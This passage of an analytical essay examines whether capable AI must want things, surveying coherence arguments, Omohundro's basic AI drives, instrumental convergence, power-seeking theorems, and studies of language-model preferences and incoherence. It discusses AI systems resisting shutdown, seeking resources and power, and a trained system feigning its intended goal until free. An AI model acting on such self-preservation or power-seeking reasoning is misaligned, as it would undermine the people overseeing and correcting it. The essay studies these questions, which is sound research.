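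One way to look for that connection is to ask what a utility function lets an observer predict. Nobody can write down $U_\pi$ without already knowing $\pi$, so it predicts nothing new. The hypothesis that a chess program is trying to win, however, predicts its moves in positions nobody has seen before. The difference also shows when circumstances change. If someone puts a jack under the inert brick, it still does nothing. The self-preserving brick, if it could act, would change its behaviour to get the same result. Varied behaviour with a constant result is decent evidence of a goal, unlike a formula that fits after the fact.

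### What coherence arguments establish

Suppose someone would pay £10 to move from Hull to York, £10 to move from York to Leeds and £10 to move from Leeds to Hull. After three moves they are back in Hull and £30 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the simplest coherence argument. An agent with circular preferences ends up with less of what it cares about than it could have had.

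In the AI version of this argument, a superintelligence would notice and repair such failures, so its preferences would become consistent. An agent with consistent preferences maximises expected utility, which sounds like having a goal. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts much of this. A superintelligent agent could spot any inconsistency that humans could, so it should look coherent to us. But he denies that coherence implies goal-directed behaviour. The person who keeps moving house in Yorkshire has lost nothing if they love moving, and a system whose preferences are about its own conduct can be coherent while ignoring the future. Inferring ambition from coherence requires a separate reason to think that the system cares about outcomes.

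The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", which they say prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards than some alternative. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent counts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't show that violating them loses the agent money. The Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem assumes two of the four axioms.

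Thornley concentrates on the axiom of Completeness, which says that for any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always has to pick something can still violate this axiom by having what he calls a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but most people still wouldn't have a preference.

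The money pump against gaps works like this:

1. The agent may take the egg, or give it up for a second choice.
2. The second choice is between the album and the egg minus a dollar.
3. The agent has a gap between the album and either version of the egg, so nothing in its preferences prevents it from passing up the egg and then picking the egg minus a dollar. It has thrown away a dollar for nothing.

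But the agent doesn't have to do this. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having passed up the egg, it takes the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness and never makes it act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences don't go in circles, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim about utility maximisers more precisely and gives a proof that it is false.

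So a very capable agent might have no preferences about many possible outcomes, and nobody could exploit it for that. This helps the case for unambitious machines only a little, because such an agent can still have strict preferences about other outcomes and pursue those as hard as it likes.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest version of the original argument. She argues that a system with conflicting preferences about outcomes loses things it cares about, which gives it a reason to change, even if some contrived utility function can describe its behaviour. In a later list of counterarguments, she adds that these changes may not make the system coherent. She gives the example of a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that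 it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

The remaining argument is fairly weak, and it applies only to something that already cares how things turn out. The inert brick has nothing to trade. The answering brick would lose nothing it values if somebody cheated it out of a house. It does have a reason to correct answers that contradict one another, but doing so makes it a better answering brick.

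### An oracle with no "me"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once sketched a machine much like the answering brick. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is from the days of GPT-2, and he labelled it preliminary brainstorming. The design has four steps:

1. Take a huge amount of data, such as everything on the internet, hide parts of it and have the system predict them. To do this well, it has to model the world that the data came from.
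2. Build it so that this model has no special entry for the system itself. It might read in the news that an AI project is using a supercomputer in Mexico, and be running on that very supercomputer, without concluding "that's me".
3. Query it with ordinary, unintelligent code, since it doesn't know that it has anybody to talk to. The code searches the model for the least improbable scenario in which someone, somewhere, discovers a cure for cancer within ten years.
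4. The program writes the scenario to disk and stops. Perhaps a university scientist combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy. People then go and try the combination.

Byrnes expected such a system to be safe because manipulation and self-preservation require a plan that runs through one's own outputs, and the system's model has no entry marked as its own output. He also looked for ways it could go wrong. The system might describe a scenario in which cancer is cured by a plague that kills everybody, and omit the plague as an irrelevant detail. To guard against this, he would check that the scenario wasn't wildly improbable and ask follow-up questions about side effects. A subtler problem appears on the second use, after newspapers have reported widely on an oracle in Mexico. Asked about Alzheimer's disease, the system may predict that scientists will consult the oracle, and then it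 has to predict what the oracle will tell them. Byrnes would instead ask for a cure found by people with no access to AI oracles.

The main objection in the comments was that nobody knows how to do step 2. A system that models its own effects on the world can often predict the world better, so training might produce a self-model whether or not anyone wanted one. Byrnes conceded part of this. He withdrew one of his examples, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, after realising that such a machine selects a prediction program, which might well have a self-model. The critic who raised the main objection agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if anybody managed to build one. Another commenter cited evolution, which has no self-model but has still filled the planet with organisms.

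Even if step 2 fails, step 1 is a plausible way to get understanding without wanting, because nothing in it rewards the system for what happens after an answer. The difficulty is that the system needs some way to choose what to think about. A model of the entire internet can't study everything equally closely, and one that spent as much effort on gravel as on tumours wouldn't be much help with cancer. Byrnes proposed that programmers direct the system's attention by hand, and pointed out that Einstein found relativity by rearranging ideas in his head rather than by trial and error in the world. That is a fair description of Einstein's method, but he presumably also wanted to find something. Byrnes said he wasn't very confident about this part.

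### A bus schedule and a supermarket

Rao gives a simpler example of foresight without desire. A printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead before the moves begin to repeat, and it is "smarter" than you if you can't memorise it, but it has no intentions. Rao uses the example to criticise how people extrapolate from AlphaGo Zero. They learn that it looks further ahead at Go than they can, imagine a system with even more "moves ahead", and infer a superintelligence with superhuman intentions.

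This works as an objection to inferring what a mind is like from a single number. It doesn't show that high capability can exist without goals, because the person who wrote the schedule did the planning. If a bridge on the route closed, the printed schedule would still list the 8.15. Rao also doesn't think capability alone justifies any special fear of AI. He would take such a fear seriously only if there were something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to be a salamander, and if its experience were more entangled with reality than ours. He accepts that a computer could have experience, but not that the AIs people are building do. The chess program is awkward for this requirement because it wins even though nobody thinks it enjoys winning.

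Grace's doubts are harder to dismiss because they concern systems that do plan. One of her imagined AIs tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts demand, thinks about comparative advantage and draws up strategies. It doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it behaves as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would. This kind of goal-directedness is real and commercially valuable, but it doesn't imply a drive to control everything.

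She argues on economic grounds that customers want goal-directed systems because otherwise somebody has to decide what to do next and ask for it. But if strong maximisers cause disasters whenever their goals are slightly off, weaker ones should cause smaller unpleasant surprises, which customers also dislike. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She concludes that the most profitable level of goal-directedness is probably well below the maximum, though higher than would be best for everyone, since some of the harm falls on people other than the customer.

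The argument depends on the small surprises coming before the big one. A system that behaved well until it had a great deal of power would give its buyers no early warning. Grace herself mentions this possibility, describing a trained system that pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act on its own.

### Getting round obstacles

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system that succeeds at long tasks despite obstacles already wants something, in a behavioural sense. Suppose a company asks an AI to get a new drug approved, which will take two years. A supplier goes bankrupt, a laboratory loses some samples and the regulator changes its forms. Nobody could have listed these problems in advance, so a fixed set of responses wouldn't be enough. If the AI gets the approval anyway, it has kept noticing that its plan was failing and finding another route to the same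 result. This is true whether or not it has any feelings about the drug. Soares counts this behaviour as wanting, so on his view an AI can't have the ability without the wanting.

The answering brick avoids this conclusion only if somebody else does the steering. A person could ask it for a plan, carry out the first step, run into trouble and come back with another question. The person and the brick would then be getting the drug approved together, with the person supplying the persistence. They could equally pursue a harmful goal this way. Byrnes listed the need for a human in the loop as one of his oracle's two main disadvantages.

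But the argument doesn't establish how much a system has to want. A chess program can overcome nearly anything its opponent does, but it has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. An AI could pursue approval for one drug relentlessly and have no interest in what happens afterward. Wanting of this kind is as broad as the range of obstacles the system can handle. That is a good reason to expect more of it in systems that do longer and messier jobs, but not yet a reason to expect them to amass vast resources.

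Training gives another reason to worry. Byrnes's oracle did not use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. He listed this as the oracle's other main disadvantage, because many people thought reinforcement learning was the way to reach superintelligence. Developers now use it to make language models reason at length and act with tools, and Byrnes has come to expect powerful systems built this way to be ruthless. If the reward depends only on the result, training strengthens whatever produced the result, and a scruple that gets in the way lowers the reward. This would fill the gap Shah found in the coherence argument by explaining why a system would care about outcomes. Developers can also reward good conduct along the way, so a system's ruthlessness should depend on how much of its conduct the reward covers.

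Commercial demand has moved in the same direction. Grace's 2022 list of possible futures included an economy in which most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents that fix software and run errands, so that future looks less likely than it did then.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

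If wanting grows with capability, larger models ought to show it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They put the questions in both orders, sampled repeatedly and turned the answers into probabilities. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between the two means and on the combined spread $s$:

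$$\Pr(\text{picks } x) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances, and $\Phi$ is the same function as in the race between two projects. If $x$ has mean 1 and $y$ has mean 0, and each has variance 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. If a model answered arbitrarily, this formula would fit its choices badly.

The fit improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1% of cases. The values larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the average value of the prizes. In 20 small scenarios, larger models valued a starting situation more closely in line with how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern vanished when the researchers replaced the realistic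 probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

This is good evidence that larger models rank things more consistently, but it is less clear whether they want any of those things. A model gives up nothing by picking a letter, and naming a painting to rescue doesn't show that it would act to rescue the painting. A system that only answers questions and wants nothing could still rank possible worlds consistently by predicting what a sensible person would reply.

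But hardly any sensible person would endorse some of the rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having such preferences when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues think this counts against mere parroting. But they also found that models' utilities become more alike with scale, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. That makes it seem more likely that the models absorbed the rankings from text than that each model worked them out.

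Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one whether it has a preference, is indifferent, or has a preferential gap, as in Thornley's wedding album example. To tell these apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's answers change.

The same study compared each model's utility for an outcome with how much power that outcome would give an AI. Larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power. Models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this did not change with scale. On this measure at least, more capable models had more orderly preferences but did not favor power more strongly.

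### The hot mess

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted the assumption behind the standard fear of misaligned AI, that a superintelligence will be "supercoherent" and pursue its one wrong goal with perfect consistency. He noted that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their aims are shifting and self-defeating. He reported a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence while another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

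Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested the idea on language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error comes from bias when it always picks the same wrong answer, and from variance when it picks a different wrong answer each time. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, a small model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, would have an error-incoherence of 25%. A large model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, would have an error-incoherence of 60%, even though its total error and its variance are both lower.

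They ran this on science and general knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI risk, with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer half was less consistent but about as accurate.

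Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to keep moving towards it.

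Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result about length may reflect the questions more than the models, because for many questions a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can.

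*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to how the paper measures incoherence. A model that made almost no errors could still be highly "incoherent" if those few were random, and this would not protect anyone it was working against. The critic adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would be extremely coherent by this definition, as would a rock. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", and the later text uses "error-incoherence".

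The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a system moving through a very large space of possible states, and that hardly any such systems steadily optimise anything, so nobody should expect an optimiser without considerable effort. The critic replies that hardly any such systems produce grammatical English either, but developers trained models to do it, and they are now putting considerable effort into systems that solve hard problems over long periods.

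Hägele and colleagues concede that their tasks had right answers, and they don't think the training had aimed at anything other than those answers. They worry that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, that objective would account for most of the error as the system became more capable.

The results of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged each preference over many samples and both orders of the question. Averaging removes the kind of noise that Hägele's team measured in single attempts. When they averaged up to 32 attempts at a question in one experiment, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias did not change. A model could therefore have stable preferences on average and still drift off task during any particular job. The frontier models in Hägele's study date from 2025, and newer ones can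 finish much longer jobs, so they presumably drift less.

A comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* predicts that the market will favor coherent systems. Incoherent systems would have trouble taking over the world, but also trouble competing with coherent ones for customers, and perhaps even for survival in training.

A comment under the critique of the 2026 paper describes a system that might outdo most people at most tasks and still have no long-term coherence. A company could build it by improving every skill except breaking an unsolved problem into pieces the system already knows how to solve. Without that skill, the system couldn't solve anything new. The commenter thinks that the industry wants this skill more than any other and measures its progress by how long a model can work coherently on a task.

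The answering brick also needs that skill if it is to find new proofs as well as check old ones. It has to keep pursuing a target through many failed attempts, and in that narrow sense it wants the proof. But the target is a string of symbols, just as a chess program's target is a position on a board, and the search doesn't require a view about who reads the result.

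## When modest goals call for large means

The self-preserving brick wants only to stay intact. Whether this goal would lead it to lie still like an ordinary brick depends on facts that aren't part of the goal, such as how often people knock down walls.

### A hundred years in a wall

Suppose the brick can send messages, and values each of the next 100 years at 1 if it is intact at the end of that year and at 0 if it isn't. If it does nothing, it has a 99% chance of getting through any given year, because people renovate and lorries reverse into things. If it secures protection, the chance rises to 99.9%. Write $p$ for the yearly chance of survival. The brick is still whole after $t$ years with probability $p^t$, so the number of intact years it expects is

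$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} p^t = \frac{p\,(1-p^{100})}{1-p}$$

This comes to about 62.8 years if the brick lies still and 95.1 years if it secures protection. It has no other wishes to weigh against the extra 32 years, so it has reason to act.

"Protection" could mean a letter to a heritage society, a glass case or control of the local planning office. If all three gave the same $p$ and used the same resources, the brick would have no preference between them, because nothing in $V$ ranks writing a letter above taking control of an office.

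Shortening the horizon can change whether the brick acts. If only the next year counts, protection gains the brick $0.999 - 0.99 = 0.009$. If acting also carries a one-off penalty of 0.01, perhaps because it draws attention, the brick does not act. With a two-year horizon, the gain rises to about 0.027, so it does. A short horizon also does little to prevent action when the danger is close. If a demolition crew is in the street and the brick has only an even chance of lasting the year without protection, it acts because protection gains it 0.499 within that year.

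If the brick's goal were instead never to act, it would not protect itself, even from someone with a hammer, because protecting itself would be an action. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions some similar goals, such as using as few resources as possible, that limit how powerful a system becomes. The exact wording of the goal matters, though, because a brick that wants to act as few times as possible over its whole existence might act once today to stop people from making it act a thousand times later.

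### The chess robot and the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, by which he meant tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture, he predicted that without careful design it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. His reasoning went roughly like this:

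1. A system with a goal gains from anything that makes it better at reaching the goal. An improvement to its own software pays off for its entire future, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A careless improvement could change the goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so it would remove them and come to behave like an expected utility maximiser.
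4. It would protect its utility function and itself, and gather more space, time, energy and matter, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

Self-protection doesn't depend on the third step, the coherence argument, in which Shah and Thornley found gaps. It only requires that a system has preferences about outcomes and can recognize that its own survival affects them. Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, but that some adults at his lectures had angrily objected.

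Bostrom turned the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five shared instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares these to petrol, which nearly all drivers stop for, wherever they are going.

Survival is the one item on this list that the brick wants for its own sake. Bostrom points out that a software agent needn't care about any particular physical object, since it can copy itself elsewhere. But if a copy doesn't count as itself, the brick has to defend the original lump of clay.

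Bostrom also says that these reasons can stop applying. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself in place and then digests part of its own brain, which it has little further use for. A brick that had found a perfectly safe wall might likewise have reason to give up intelligence it no longer needed. Goal preservation is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

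### Pinker, LeCun and the coffee

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He attributes megalomaniac despots to natural selection, which shaped certain circuits in one kind of primate, and he finds it telling that so few prophets of AI imagine a machine that can solve any problem but has no desire to dominate anybody. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, arguing that animals evolved a drive to dominate because they competed with one another, and that machines have no such history.

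Pinker and LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate seems right about final goals. Bostrom agrees with it, and it is more or less the orthogonality thesis. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the danger doesn't depend on such a drive. A machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. Pinker and LeCun are talking about the machine's final goals, $V$, while Russell is talking about what the search finds once $V$ is in place.

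LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it an objective like that without safeguards. This moves the disagreement to engineering, where it probably belongs. Russell's example shows that the machine has a reason to resist being switched off, but not how strong that reason is. Fetching coffee takes two minutes, hardly anyone will reach for the switch in that time, and disabling it would delay the coffee, so a sensible machine would just fetch the coffee. The reason to resist gets stronger as the job gets longer and interruption becomes more likely.

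Another objection is that a chess program's goal means nothing outside chess. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that people define such a goal relative to a search space of legal moves, so no amount of computing power could make the program look for moves outside it. This is true of traditional chess programs, but Omohundro's robot and the brick model the world beyond the board. The essay anticipates a reply about systems with a wider search space.

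### Free lunches

These arguments are informal, and it is easy to nod along to them without noticing what they assume. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, wrote the assumptions down. They model the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. An agent holds resources, spends them on actions in the various regions, and may get new resources back. Its utility is the sum of what it thinks of each region at the end:

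$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

If $U_i$ is the same whatever happens in region $i$, the agent is indifferent to that region. If people live there, one might hope that an indifferent agent would leave them alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within a region that yields new resources and may need some to get started, but doesn't use those up. Solar panels are their example, because they cost energy to make and later pay it back. A "free lunch" needs nothing to start with. They prove three things:

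1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there fits alongside its best overall strategy, then at least one best strategy does something there that yields resources. The lunch can't make the agent worse off.
2. If the resources from that lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy does so.
3. The same holds when the agent cares about the region a little. Let $u$ be the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources, $u'$ what it can do with them, and $\Delta$ the largest difference that events in the region can make to its utility. The agent interferes whenever $u' > u + \Delta$.

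The third result fits the brick quite well if we treat expected years as certain. If the brick can secure protection only by taking over the housing estate next door, then $u$ is 62.8 and $u'$ is 95.1. A brick that cared about the estate would still take it over if it valued the estate at less than 32 intact years.

A toy universe in the same paper shows that an agent's caring about a region may not protect the people who live there. Every region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s, and it can permanently burn one bit to get the energy to flip another. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns that region down to at most one bit. If it cares about the region, it turns what it can into 1s and burns nearly everything else. Inhabitants who valued the original pattern would lose out in both cases.

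Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to dispute the view that a powerful AI would ignore humanity because resources are so plentiful. They reply that people who hold this view must show not only that there is more energy elsewhere, but that taking Earth's resources as well would use more resources than it gained. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They give a similar answer to people who expect AI to prefer trade. The agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking would, which depends on how strong the other side is.

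Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems aren't mathematically difficult, and the premises already contain most of the conclusion. The theorems assume an agent that knows everything relevant and maximises exactly. The definition of a "cheap lunch" also excludes permanent losses, so the theorems don't cover assets that take more resources to acquire than they return. The agent is also modelled as standing outside the universe it acts on, which makes its survival awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a crude fix, in which the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. Applying the theorems to a brick whose entire goal concerns itself, a piece of that universe, would rely heavily on this fix.

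### Shuffling the rewards

The regions model considers one utility function at a time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common power-seeking is across goals. It is partly a response to people such as LeCun and Pinker, who suspect that the whole worry comes from treating machines as people.

They work with Markov decision processes, which are simple models of choice. There is a finite set of states, each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and every state carries a reward. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

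$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state that it can never leave has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

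Turner and colleagues' main results show that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and call something true for most reward functions if it holds in at least half the shuffles. For example, suppose an agent is at a fork in a corridor. One way leads to "off", where the agent remains for ever, and the other leads to three rooms, any of which it can settle in. Only the long-run average reward counts. The rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 9 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best to avoid "off".

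Their original theorem guaranteed only the half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to three-quarters for a small world with the same four end points as the corridor, and showed that the tendency gets stronger with more alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, a live player can reach thousands of situations, while a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice.

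One corollary is that, for any particular spot where a robot could idle for ever, most reward functions would have it end up somewhere else. Few shuffles therefore favour lying in one wall until the end of time. But the brick has one definite goal, which nobody chose by shuffling, so the sum over 100 years is a better guide to what it will do than a count of all the goals it might have had. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some shuffles likelier than others. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

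The theorems apply to exactly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Power is also an average over goals, so in some worlds most goals are better served by not seeking a powerful state. Turner and colleagues do not formally explain when an agent that gains power takes it from others, though they conjecture that agents which value the distant future would gather resources at others' expense.

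The theorems apply even less directly to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis to learned goals in 2023. They argued that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But the paper also notes that Turner, the theorems' lead author, has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

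### Worth having and worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, but very few try to become one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses this example to separate two claims that Bostrom conflates. Resources may be valuable to an agent if it has them, but whether it should pursue them depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and its alternatives. An AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire a better brain or a stockpile of metal, because doing so would delay the milk.

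Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. He gives her a choice between $n$ acts and asks which ones she is more likely than $1/n$ to pick. He finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

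A partial answer is that Gallow's method treats how much Sia likes one possible world as independent of how much she likes any other, however similar the two are. Goals that people would recognise aren't like that. Someone who wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them about as much as the same world with a million and one, so a factory that helps produce one such world helps produce many others. Gallow has said that his way of spreading probabilities over desires is the place to object, and he fairly asks his critics what they would use instead.

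A particular plan that begins with "improve technology" may be no likelier to suit Sia than one that doesn't, but there could be far more plans worth having that begin that way. Gallow's third bias, toward acts that keep options open, partly reflects this, since such an act is the first step of more contingency plans. He replies that these acts also leave more to chance, which Sia is biased against, and that he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision. His uncertainty seems right for an agent one knows nothing about.

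The self-preserving brick's desire, though, is specified in its description rather than drawn at random, and ordinary expected utility theory, which is Gallow's own standard, gives 95.1 against 62.8. His remaining criticism is that costs must be counted, and the short-sighted brick shows that they can decide the choice.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides the thesis further into three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe require the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad has plenty of use for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The brick has no such values, so it would refrain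 only if robbing the bank wouldn't help it. The third claim still doesn't follow, since a preservation order and a good fence might give the brick nearly everything it wants.

### What makes a goal expensive

The most obvious feature is the time horizon. Two years were enough to make the cautious brick act, and over a century the benefits of protection far outweighed its downsides. Discounting makes the distant future matter less by counting each year as a fixed fraction of the year before, but Bostrom argues that this needn't stop an agent from expanding. Discounting shrinks the value of resources that arrive in a hundred million years, but it shrinks what the agent gives up now to send for them by the same factor.

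A goal can also be unbounded. A paperclip maximiser can always use more metal, because more paperclips always score higher. The brick's score can't go above 100, which looks like a natural limit on its ambition.

Bostrom uses an example to test whether limiting an AI's goal is enough to limit what it does. *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI that wants to make exactly ten paperclips, makes them, and then always finds more value in checking that there are ten than in stopping. It might have miscounted, or one paperclip could be slightly too short. In the version in Bostrom's 2012 paper, the goal is 32 paperclips, and the agent keeps acquiring resources to run more batches of tests. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but the agent never stops as long as testing doesn't use up anything it cares about and no other action scores higher.

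The same thing happens to the brick. Suppose it can keep cutting its yearly risk of destruction by a factor of ten:

| Risk of destruction each year | Expected intact years out of 100 | Gain from the last cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62.8 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1 | 32.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995 | 0.045 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9995 | 0.0045 |

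If each cut in risk carries a penalty of 0.01, the brick makes the first four and declines the fifth. If there is no penalty, it makes them all, and the later ones probably involve some ambitious engineering. So a bounded goal limits how much an agent can gain, but what it will do to become slightly more certain of success depends on the penalty. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make the penalty much smaller, because launching a single self-reproducing space probe could be enough to gather resources indefinitely. In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet still harvests the rest of the cosmos, partly to build better defences for the planet.

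The brick's desire for certainty can also work in people's favour. An attempt to take over the planning office might fail and lead angry people to smash the brick. By the original figures, the brick would accept a scheme with up to a 34% chance of getting it smashed at once, since $0.66 \times 95.1$ is about 62.8. But it would much prefer to achieve the same thing at no risk by writing to the heritage society. A brick that wants to be safe therefore has good reason to avoid offending people, but only while they are strong enough to retaliate.

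Indifference to side effects also makes large means attractive. The brick in the table counts only its own years, so evicting a street's residents doesn't reduce $V$ unless they fight back. If $V$ also had a term that subtracted something for harm to people, the later rows of the table would stop being attractive well before the resources required increased. The term need not be very large, because the later gains are so small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can want power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

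Thorstad thinks advanced systems are likely to have such weights. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, since GPT-4o was describing a choice it didn't face.

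### Good enough

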